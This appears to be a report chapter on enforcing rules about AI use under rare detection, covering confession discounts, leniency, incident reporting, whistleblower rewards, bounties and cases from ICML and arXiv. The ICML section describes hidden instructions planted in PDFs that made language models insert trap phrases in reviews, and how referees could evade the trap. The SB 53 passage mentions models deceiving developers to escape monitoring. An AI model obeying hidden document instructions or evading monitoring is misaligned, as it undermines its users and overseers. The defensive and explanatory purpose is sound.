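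Too large a discount does harm even when detection is adequate. If the employer in the example could confess for $20,000, it would gain $180,000 a year from a violation that the full penalty would make unprofitable. Guerrero and Innes found a similar pattern in American states that gave firms legal protection for auditing their own environmental compliance. In data on state industries from 1989 to 2003, limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it because firms had less reason to prevent violations.

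Kaplow and Shavell describe their payment as a kind of tax on breaking the rule. A legislature that wants a ban can refuse the discount to anyone who has used it recently. Companies would then confess mainly to violations they did not plan, such as a manager approving dismissals without reading them, against company policy.

The reduced penalty should also depend on when the violator comes forward. Once an inspector has announced a visit, the employer has an 80% chance of being caught and would pay up to $10 million to avoid the full penalty. If the reduced penalty stayed the same after the announcement, employers could wait until then to confess.

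Even with a well-chosen payment, some violators will stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some underestimate the odds of being caught or do not know that they have broken the law, and others know that they are unlikely to be caught. An employer that runs a scoring program on its own computer is in the last group. An employer worth $1 million would also refuse to pay $200,000, since it can lose only $16,000 on average by staying silent.

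### Confessions, declarations and races to confess

Besides encouraging violators to confess, a regulator can require a routine declaration, in which everyone under the rule answers the same questions whether or not they have broken it, as taxpayers do on a return. Lying on the declaration is then a separate offence. The questions have to be specific, because nearly every large employer would tick a box marked "we use automated tools", and that answer would not help an inspector. If employers had to state how many dismissals followed a software recommendation, and who reviewed each one, she could check their answers against their records.

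A leniency programme offers full or partial immunity to the first member of a group to confess. Competition authorities use it against cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices. It relies on the members' distrust of each other. Suppose a retailer delegates dismissal decisions to an AI through a consultant, each is liable for $12.5 million, and the first to confess pays nothing. If the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that the consultant will confess this year, its own chance of detection rises from 1.6% to about 11.4%, and its expected penalty rises from $200,000 to about $1.43 million. An employer that delegates on its own has no partner who could confess, although its staff might report it.

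### What happened when regulators offered leniency

The United States made its leniency programme for cartels more generous in 1993. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) studied every American cartel indictment and information report, another kind of formal charge, over 20 years. Because undetected cartels can't be counted, Miller used a model to predict how discoveries would change if leniency worked. They should jump when confessions start to come in, then fall as fewer cartels form. The data fitted that pattern, which is good evidence that leniency improved both detection and deterrence, though this depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Brenner, 2009) found no sign that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder, but its data ended in 2003, soon after the Commission revised the programme.

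Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), in *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders*, estimated that 80–90% of leniency applications to the US Department of Justice came after it had opened an investigation. Cartels can also plan for this by agreeing to confess as soon as an inquiry begins. If two firms do so, each has an even chance of being first, which halves the penalty it expects.

Laboratory experiments let researchers observe cartels that would go undetected outside the lab. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* found that leniency deterred subjects from forming cartels but made the surviving cartels more stable. A related experiment found that a high fine with leniency deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them itself, apparently because members feared that a partner would report them. This is the best available evidence that a large penalty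 can work with hardly any inspection, but it applies only to violations that need accomplices.

The US Environmental Protection Agency offers leniency to firms that act alone. Under its Audit Policy, which began in 1995, the agency can reduce or waive penalties for a firm that looks for its own violations. The firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before the agency would probably have found it. It must usually correct the violation within 60 days of discovery. Repeat violations and those causing serious harm do not qualify.

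Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 self-reporting facilities with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement, for a matched sample of 19,986 facilities in all. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals than the comparison group and received 17% fewer inspections. Both effects came from facilities with clean records, and those with recent violations showed no significant change in either. The journal version, Toffel and Short (2011), likewise concludes that disclosing firms improved and that regulators moved enforcement resources away from them.

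The matching makes the groups similar in their recorded characteristics, but a firm that reports itself may already have decided to improve its practices. The policy also requires internal audits, which might prevent accidents even without reduced penalties. If the results carry over, confessions would help an enforcer choose which employers with clean records to leave alone, but would be of little use in judging past offenders.

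Firms mostly use the policy for small matters. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found through normal enforcement, and concluded that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and more likely to involve reporting than emissions. More than 10,000 entities have disclosed violations since 1995, according to National Law Review, and about 55% of the violations fell under a law that mainly requires firms to report the chemicals they hold and release. An employer might similarly report that it sent a notice late but not admit that nobody read the files.

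It is unclear whether confessing to serious violations reduces the penalty. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Do Companies Benefit from Self-Disclosing FCPA Violations?* (2014) discusses an analysis by Bruce Hinchey of American foreign-bribery cases from 2002 to 2009. Companies that had reported themselves paid somewhat more, relative to the size of the bribe, than companies that had not. The blog calls the evidence inconclusive. The comparison could make confession look worse than it is, because it would leave out any company that confessed and escaped a penalty. But companies deciding whether to confess see the same cases, and they may conclude that confessing does not reduce penalties.

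### Incident reports in AI law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to report incidents by set deadlines. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

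Developers can often report an incident without admitting to anything unlawful, because an incident is not necessarily a violation. But SB 53 also punishes developers who break their own published safety frameworks, and an incident report could reveal such a breach. Suppose a developer has broken its framework and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Reporting the incident would cost it up to $1 million. Staying silent would add a second violation, so it could cost $2 million if discovered. Silence is therefore cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. A penalty of $200,000 for developers who report promptly would lower that threshold to 10%, but neither law sets out such a discount.

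SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which limits the damage that reporting does to a developer's reputation. American aviation goes further by also reducing penalties. Pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that they report within ten days. The scheme dates from 1975, but Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by government auditors that it had no formal national programme to measure its effectiveness.

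### Whether disclosure rules punish honesty

Rules on AI use in professional work rely mostly on declarations. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify that generative AI had not drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to say at submission whether and how they used AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors to disclose their use of language models for its 2026 meeting.

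Few authors seem to comply with such rules. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, usually one requiring disclosure. They examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and 76 disclosed any use of AI. Many of the other authors may not have used AI, or may have used it only for editing that their journal exempted, so the violation rate cannot be calculated from these figures. But He and Bu also estimated that AI-assisted writing had grown as fast in journals with policies as in those without, so the number of papers that used AI is probably well above 76.

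One reason people stay silent about their AI use is that disclosing it lowers others' trust in them. In 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) had people judge professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others. People trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The effect was smaller among people with favourable attitudes to technology, but it did not disappear. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when users disclosed it themselves, so discovery carries a social penalty on top of any official one.

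Employers react in a similar way. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found, in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, that people who used AI at work expected others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others did judge them this way. These judgments also affected how people assessed job candidates, though evaluators who used AI themselves were less harsh.

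*Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong et al., 2025) showed 1,970 people the same news article, written by a person, with different statements about AI assistance. Readers rated it lower when the statement said that the author had used AI, even though the article was no worse. Language models acting as raters did the same. In most of these experiments, people judged strangers in invented situations, and the penalty may fade as AI use becomes ordinary, but the studies so far have all found a penalty.

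The calculation of the confession payment should also include what authors lose by being honest. Suppose that admitting AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 5 percentage points, and that acceptance is worth $10,000 to the author. Honesty then costs the author $500 on average. If an editor has a 1% chance of discovering a false declaration, the penalty for lying would have to exceed $50,000 to deter it, far more than most journals could impose. Authors who admit using AI take a loss that those who lie avoid, even when the rules allow that use.

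Editors could reduce that disadvantage by keeping declarations from referees until they have judged the paper. This is harder to do with dismissals, because the worker who receives California's notice is the one most likely to sue. An employer that reviews the case properly and sends the notice invites a challenge that another employer avoids by hiding its software. A separate, confidential declaration to the regulator would let inspectors compare the two employers' records, but it could not replace the notice to the worker.

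## Rewards for whistleblowers

An employer can more easily hide its use of software from inspectors and dismissed workers than from its own staff. Someone in the personnel department usually knows that no human reads the files, and can tell the enforcer even if inspectors rarely visit.

If ten employees know about the violation in the running example and each has a 3% chance a year of reporting it, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The violation goes undetected only if inspectors miss it too, so the detection probability rises from 1.6% to about 27%. The penalty needed falls from $12.5 million to about $730,000, which far more employers could pay.

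| Employees who know | Detection probability | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | $12.5 million |
| 1 | 4.6% | $4.4 million |
| 3 | 10.2% | $2.0 million |
| 10 | 27.4% | $730,000 |
| 30 | 60.5% | $330,000 |

These figures hold only if every report leads to a penalty. If only half did, the penalty needed with ten insiders would be about $1.3 million. The figures also depend on employees deciding independently, which is more doubtful because colleagues talk to each other, each may wait for someone else to go first, and the employer can choose whom to trust. If the ten would either all speak or all keep quiet, the penalty needed is $4.4 million, the same as with one insider.

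Rewards for colleagues don't help when a person works alone, because nobody else may know of the violation, as when a referee pastes a paper into a chatbot at home. Delegation also reduces the number of insiders. An employer that replaces a ten-person personnel department with a program and one manager loses nine possible witnesses, and the penalty needed to deter it rises sixfold. The software vendor's engineers may still be able to see that a customer approves every dismissal within seconds, and one engineer could report many employers.

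### How reward programmes pay

The oldest large programme is the US False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to catch contractors who cheated the Union army. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, and the court keeps the complaint secret while the Department of Justice decides whether to take over the case. The violator owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15–25% of the money if the department takes over, and 25–30% if it does not. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) reports that whistleblowers' tips accounted for around 70% of the civil fraud money the government recovered between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. In the 2025 fiscal year, whistleblowers filed almost 1,300 suits, and total recoveries passed $6.8 billion.

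The act covers only fraud against the government, so it would not apply to an ordinary employer that lets software choose whom to dismiss. It might apply to a hospital that billed a public insurer for a doctor's assessment when a program had done the assessment.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has paid for tips since Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. Whistleblowers send information to the agency and cannot sue under the programme. If their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay them between 10% and 30% of the money, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

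In the 2026 fiscal year, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, compared with $60 million for 48 people the year before, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The average was about $2.4 million per recipient, but the SEC made only one award for every 400 tips. That ratio is rough because awards are often for tips from earlier years. In 2025, the agency turned down 275 claimants, according to Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026).

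A whistleblower who is promised a share of a sanction gets nothing if the agency never brings the case. The SEC's enforcement actions fell from 456 in 2025, already the lowest number in at least 20 years, to 348 in 2026. If this continues, future whistleblowers will have fewer sanctions to share in, and some may decide that a tip isn't worth the risk. An agency that loses interest in enforcing a rule also discourages the tips that could have made up for its inattention.

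### Whether paying for tips works

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act's rewards for whistleblowers are often available because the government is a major customer, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish that the rewards caused the gap.

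*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compares parts of the country where federal appeals court rulings had made suing under the False Claims Act more or less rewarding. Stronger incentives led to more suits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If money had mainly attracted people with invented complaints, those shares should have fallen.

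A legislature wants whistleblowing to reduce violations as well as produce tips. Jaron Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, studied firms whose employees had complained to the Labor Department of retaliation for reporting financial misconduct. These firms became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax than similar firms, and the change lasted at least two years. The study shows that whistleblowing changes firms' behaviour, but it does not show that rewards do, because these employees came forward without needing one.

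In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the federal reward introduced in 2010 reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12–22%. They compared firms for which whistleblower rewards were new with firms that already faced paid whistleblowers under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. This is the most direct evidence that rewards deter fraud, though researchers can only count the frauds that someone discovers.

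European governments have been more sceptical. In 2014, two British financial regulators told Parliament that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2021) reviewed such claims in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* and concluded that many had no empirical support or contradicted existing research. In November 2025, however, Britain's tax authority began offering informants 15–30% of the extra tax it collects in large cases.

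Most of this evidence concerns fraud, where a whistleblower can bring invoices or a second set of accounts. A personnel clerk who reports that her manager never reads the files may have only her own testimony. Rewards would work less well for delegation limits unless employers or vendors also had to keep records that could confirm such reports.

### What reporting costs the whistleblower

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, using interviews and news reports. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Organisations retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, a range that reflects cases where the sources are unclear. Between 20% and 30%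 lost their jobs unjustly, four received death threats, and reporting harmed the careers of 43–57%.

Beri and Baker sampled only well-known people whose tips succeeded, so these rates do not describe whistleblowers in general. They acknowledge that the sample leaves out everyone whose report led nowhere and everyone who decided not to report. Fame probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. Retaliation could be rarer among unknown whistleblowers, or more common because their employers had less to fear from the press. In a different sample, Dyck and his colleagues found that 82% of the named employees who exposed a fraud said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties changed.

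Protection against these losses makes people more willing to speak up. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* that employees filed more workplace-safety complaints after their state raised unemployment benefits. The benefits reduce the income employees lose if they are fired, but don't reward them for complaining.

### How large a reward should be

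Yehonatan Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) models the reward as compensation for the whistleblower's losses. According to Beri and Baker's summary, the best reward rises with what the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting and with what the violator expects to gain. Deterring a violator with more to gain requires a greater chance of detection, so the reward has to be large enough to persuade employees who have more to lose. Rewards can also attract false reports, which weaken deterrence when they succeed, just as inspectors' mistakes do.

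In the running example, these forces set a lower and an upper limit on the reward. Suppose a clerk earns $80,000 a year and has a 60% chance of retaliation that costs her two years' pay. Reporting then costs her $96,000 on average. If a true tip succeeds 80% of the time, the reward has to exceed $120,000 to make reporting worthwhile. If a fabricated tip succeeds 5% of the time and carries the same risk of retaliation, fabrication pays only when the reward exceeds $1.92 million. Any reward between the two sums therefore encourages true tips without encouraging fabricated ones.

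With a $730,000 penalty, the clerk would need a share of at least 16%, which is within the SEC's range. But 30% of a $12.5 million penalty is $3.75 million, enough to make a fabricated tip worth $187,500 on average. Combining a very large penalty with a percentage reward can therefore encourage people to frame employers who have complied. A cap on the reward would prevent this. Small penalties create the opposite problem. California's $500 penalty for an unlawful dismissal would yield a reward of at most $150, and under a rule like the SEC's, an employer would have to make more than 2,000 unlawful dismissals before anyone could receive a reward.

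Beri and Baker add that the reward must be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise, an employer and an employee could arrange a violation, report it and share the profit. They suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10–30% of sanctions, unless the sanctions are already large enough, because some would be giving up very lucrative careers.

An employer could also pay its staff to keep quiet. In the running example, paying each of the ten insiders $20,000 a year would use up the entire $200,000 gain. A firm that relies on one loyal manager could buy her silence for less.

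### False tips, bypassed managers and distrust

Critics of rewards worry most about false accusations. Beri and Baker reply that what matters is how many false tips succeed, since offices already sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful ones. Suppose that each year 2% of the 10,000 employers in the running example were complying but faced a fabricated tip, and that 5% of these tips succeeded. The enforcer would wrongly penalise ten employers a year. At $730,000 each, these penalties would total $7.3 million, much less than the $25 million from two mistaken penalties of $12.5 million.

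False tips can still waste investigators' time. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower protection*, ran a laboratory experiment in which employees could report misconduct truthfully or falsely. When the law protected anyone who claimed to believe their report, both true and false reports increased. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Protecting only employees who had evidence reduced the problem, but a strict standard also discourages honest employees who have seen only part of a violation.

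A whistleblower programme needs staff to sort tips. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC's programme has only 30 to 50 employees, which at the current volume means more than 500 tips a year per employee. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that lawyers who represent whistleblowers say AI is leading to a surge of tips. If language models also make it easy to write a plausible complaint, sorting tips will get harder.

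Companies object that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government instead of letting managers fix the problem. Internal reports are valuable, and Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that firms whose staff used internal hotlines more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. But most whistleblowers seem to try their managers anyway. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had sued drug companies under the False Claims Act, which pays whistleblowers very well. Of the 22 insiders, 18 had first tried to fix the matter internally. In Beri and Baker's sample, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the last reports went outside it.

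The SEC tries to preserve internal reporting by counting it in the whistleblower's favour when it sets the award. If an employee tells the company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC also treats her report as made on the day she told the company. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, which gives a cautious employee a reason to go there first.

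Payment may also crowd out moral motives, so that people who would have reported out of conscience hold back to avoid looking greedy. Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 87% of their cases and financial ones in 27%, although only four of the 30 people had used a legal process that could have paid them. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) surveyed more than 2,000 employees for *The Incentives Matrix* and concluded that rewards may be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, when people already feel strongly about the misconduct. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran a laboratory experiment for *Motivating Whistleblowers* and found that rewards substantially increased reporting without substantially crowding out other motives. Many clerks would probably think a manager who approves dismissals without reading them is lazy, not wicked, and for violations like that a reward should encourage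 more reports than it discourages.

There is less evidence on distrust within organisations, and researchers have yet to measure how much rewards change the way colleagues treat each other. A firm that expects its staff to inform on it may tell fewer people what it is doing, which makes honest work harder too. Telling fewer people would also weaken the scheme, since reducing the number of insiders from ten to three raises the penalty needed from $730,000 to $2 million. Lawyers at Womble Bond Dickinson warn in National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) that a Californian proposal to reward privacy whistleblowers would protect even employees whose reports had no merit, making it risky to dismiss them for unrelated reasons.

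### Which AI laws pay

The AI laws now in force protect whistleblowers without paying them. California's SB 53 bars the largest AI developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting, and requires them to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the law protects safety disclosures only when the risk is catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act relies on an earlier directive that requires employers to provide reporting channels and bans retaliation, but does not require rewards.

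Congress is considering a broader protection, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover people who report a breach of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the danger broke no law. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away in an employment contract. Contracts have silenced AI workers before. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI later backed down.

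Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version provides rewards. According to Luskin, this is because Congress usually offers rewards only as part of a law that regulates a whole industry, and it has not passed one for AI.

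The bill would do little for the clerk in the running example, because she works for a retailer, not an AI company, and the rule she saw broken is a state law. California's labour code already forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report breaches of state law, but it gives those staff no share of the penalty. The closest thing to a reward is the state's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees sue for labour-law penalties and, since 2024, keep 35% of them. Employees must have suffered the violation themselves, so the clerk might be able to sue if she were dismissed, but not if she kept her job.

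In February 2026, California's privacy agency backed a bill, AB 2021, that would have paid insiders 15–33% of the fines or settlements their tips produced. The agency already received about 150 consumer complaints a week, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026), but it wanted more tips from people with technical knowledge. Consumers cannot see what a company does with their data. One of the agency's officials argued in an announcement by CalPrivacy (2026) that protection alone "does little to motivate whistleblowers to take the first step".

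The bill failed. LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) lists no action after March 2, when the Assembly referred it to committee, and the legislative session ended on August 31.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has asked workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a secure portal. An article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, describes confidential handling of complaints but mentions no payment. Her office can act on the reports under existing laws on data security and hacking, and under the RAISE Act once it takes effect. Asking for tips without offering rewards costs the state little, and it will show how many insiders come forward without being paid.

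In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to encourage tips about AI chip smuggling. It would give people who report breaches of export controls 10–30% of the resulting fines. Smuggling suits a reward programme better than unlawful dismissals do because it involves sellers, shippers and buyers, each with staff who know something. It also leaves evidence such as invoices and missing hardware, and the fines can be large. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that interest in enforcement rose again that month, when members of both parties pushed for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill.

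Existing programmes cover some AI violations indirectly. If a listed company falsely told investors that people reviewed all its automated decisions, an employee who reported it could qualify for an SEC award. The violation would be the lie to investors, even if the delegation itself was lawful.

### Whistleblowers in agreements between states

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would need evidence that the others were complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list whistleblower programmes among six ways to get it, alongside monitoring AI chips, interviewing staff and gathering intelligence. They describe whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, since they need no new technology. Staff would report privately to a designated body, and only about breaches of the agreement, to avoid exposing other secrets. Baker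 and colleagues are unsure how effective such a programme would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people work on it and how likely each is to report it. If 200 people work on the project and each has a 0.5% chance a year of reporting it, the yearly chance that someone does is about 63%. If the government picks more loyal people and each person's chance falls to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only 20 people, each with a 0.5% chance, the overall chance is under 10%. If an agreement limited how much AI research a country could automate, a country that broke it would therefore have fewer people who could report the violation.

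The idea predates AI. The physicist Joseph Rotblat argued in the 1990s that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require each country to give its citizens a legal right and duty to report violations to an international body. A government intent on cheating would not honour such a law, and it can punish informers far more severely than by dismissing them. Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he revealed its nuclear weapons programme in 1986.

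Beri and Baker suggest offering special visas to foreign whistleblowers and witness protection to people who receive threats. An international body usually can't collect a fine from a powerful state, so it couldn't reward informants with a percentage of the fine. The parties would instead need to pay into a fund in advance and promise informants a fixed sum and a safe place to live with their families.

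### Bounties open to anyone

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed "fine-insured bounties," which would extend rewards beyond insiders. Anyone who proved a violation would collect a bounty, and the violator would pay a fine. The law would require everyone to hold insurance against such fines to make sure they get paid. The government would set the fines and bounties and judge the cases, while private investigators would detect violations.

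The insurance addresses the problem of violators who cannot pay the full penalty, because the insurer of an employer worth $1 million would owe the entire $12.5 million. At a detection probability of 1.6%, insuring an employer that delegates dismissals would cost the insurer an average of $200,000 a year, so it would charge at least that much or refuse coverage. An employer that could convince the insurer it complied would pay little. Insurers would therefore want to see software logs and personnel files, and would require much of the monitoring that the state had avoided as a condition of coverage.

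Bounties also change Becker's calculation. In 1974, Becker and Stigler suggested paying private enforcers, and William Landes and Richard Posner replied a year later in *The Private Enforcement of Law*. When private enforcers keep the fine, raising it attracts more of them, so detection increases along with the penalty. With such bounties, a legislature could not combine a very large penalty with very rare detection unless it separated the bounty from the fine.

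False accusations by strangers would be harder to prevent than those by employees. If the bounty were half of a $12.5 million fine, a fabricated case with a 5% chance of success would be worth more than $300,000, and a stranger would have no job to lose by bringing it. Accusers would need to face a heavy fine for fabrication and carry their own insurance to cover it.

New York City already runs a small bounty scheme for idling trucks. People who film a truck idling for too long can receive a quarter of the fine, and they submit tens of thousands of complaints a year. They can do this because the violation happens in the street and a short video proves it. Strangers can't observe an unlawful dismissal this way, so the people best placed to claim a bounty for one would be former staff, consultants and vendors' engineers. An ordinary whistleblower programme could pay most of them without requiring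 every employer to buy insurance.

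## Limits on AI use already enforced by rare detection

California's rule on dismissals takes effect in July 2027, so nobody knows yet how well employers will obey it. Other limits on AI use have been in force long enough to produce figures. A machine-learning conference, a repository of scientific papers and courts in dozens of countries have punished people for misusing AI, and New York City has had a law on hiring software since 2023. In each case, the enforcer finds only some violations.

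### Hidden instructions at a machine-learning conference

The machine-learning conference ICML had two policies for referees' use of language models at its 2026 meeting. Policy A banned this use at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Policy B let referees use a model to understand a paper and polish their prose, but not to judge the paper, for example by asking for its strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors. The organisers put referees under Policy A only if they had chosen it or said that either policy was fine.

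To catch referees who used chatbots, the organisers then had a program draw two phrases at random for every submitted paper from a dictionary of 170,000. The program added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. A referee who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the conference website would therefore usually submit a review containing both phrases.

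Chance matches are extremely rare, because the dictionary allows about 14 billion pairs. If a human-written review happened to contain ten of the phrases, it would contain 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the pair drawn for that paper would be about 1 in 320 million. A person also checked every match, in case the referee had only mentioned finding the hidden text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' announcement of the results, puts the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 1 in 10,000. The organisers did not use general AI-text detectors, which can mistake human writing for a machine's.

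The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 referees. Of these referees, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for active submissions, meaning that they reviewed other papers in return for a submission. The organisers rejected the 497 submissions tied to these referees, about 2% of all submissions, for the referees' violations of Policy A, whatever the papers' merits. The other 108 referees were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so the organisers could only delete their reviews. The organisers also removed the 51 referees who had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

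These figures cover only careless violations, as the organisers point out. Anyone who knew about the hidden text could remove it, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If that rate held, referees pasted in roughly 1,000 AI-written reviews, of which 795 were flagged. A referee who read the model's answer and retyped its points in different words would not be detected, so the count does not show how common this was.

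The share of referees who broke the rule is also unknown, because the organisers did not announce how many were under Policy A. If there were 5,000, about 10% of them pasted in at least one review. If there were 15,000, about 3% did.

The penalty was probably large enough to deter anyone who weighed the odds of getting caught. Suppose a submission has a one in four chance of acceptance and acceptance is worth $10,000 to the referee. A rejection then costs $2,500 on average, so at an 80% chance of detection the expected penalty for pasting is $2,000. If pasting saves ten hours that the referee values at $50 each, the gain is only $500. A referee who did this sum would stop pasting, but might spend an hour rewording the model's answer instead of writing the review. The 506 who pasted anyway had probably not heard about the trap or did not think about it.

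It helps an enforcer to announce how often it will inspect, but disclosing the inspection method can help violators avoid detection. Referees at later conferences now know to search for hidden text, so if the same trap caught fewer of them, they might be complying more or hiding violations better. ICML planned to randomly assign some referees to the two policies and compare the results, which could show whether the ban changes reviews but not whether the rejections deter violations.

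The organisers took no action under Policy B. That policy let a referee upload a paper and have the model polish the review, so the two phrases might appear without any violation. Policy B resembles a duty of human review, since it allows the tool but reserves the judgement for a person. ICML could enforce only the stricter ban, under which any use was a violation and the organisers did not need to determine whether the referee or the model had judged the paper.

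The rival conference ICLR required disclosure of AI use instead of banning it. It used AI-text detectors only to pick out papers and reviews for senior referees to examine, and it punished people only on concrete evidence, such as references to nonexistent papers.

### arXiv's one-year ban

Invented references are also the main evidence in the second case. Scientists post papers on the website arXiv before peer review, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who post a language model's output without checking it. According to 404 Media, they are banned for a year, and after that a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

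Gault (2026) reports that arXiv still lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the research is good enough. The ban applies only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. Dietterich's examples were invented references and remarks that a chatbot had left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the author to replace a table's made-up numbers with real ones. An invented reference proves the violation regardless of which program wrote it, because an author who had looked it up would have found that it did not exist.

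arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints about papers already on the site, according to the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026). Volunteer moderators also flag papers. The chair of the relevant section must confirm the evidence before arXiv bans anyone, and authors can appeal (ETV Bharat, 2026). All co-authors normally share responsibility, except those whose names were added without their consent. If a member of a large collaboration posts a paper without clearance, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration.

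The ban has turned out a little milder than Dietterich announced. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier in July that the requirement for prior peer review applies "in a number of cases", depending on the offence, and usually ends after three peer-reviewed papers.

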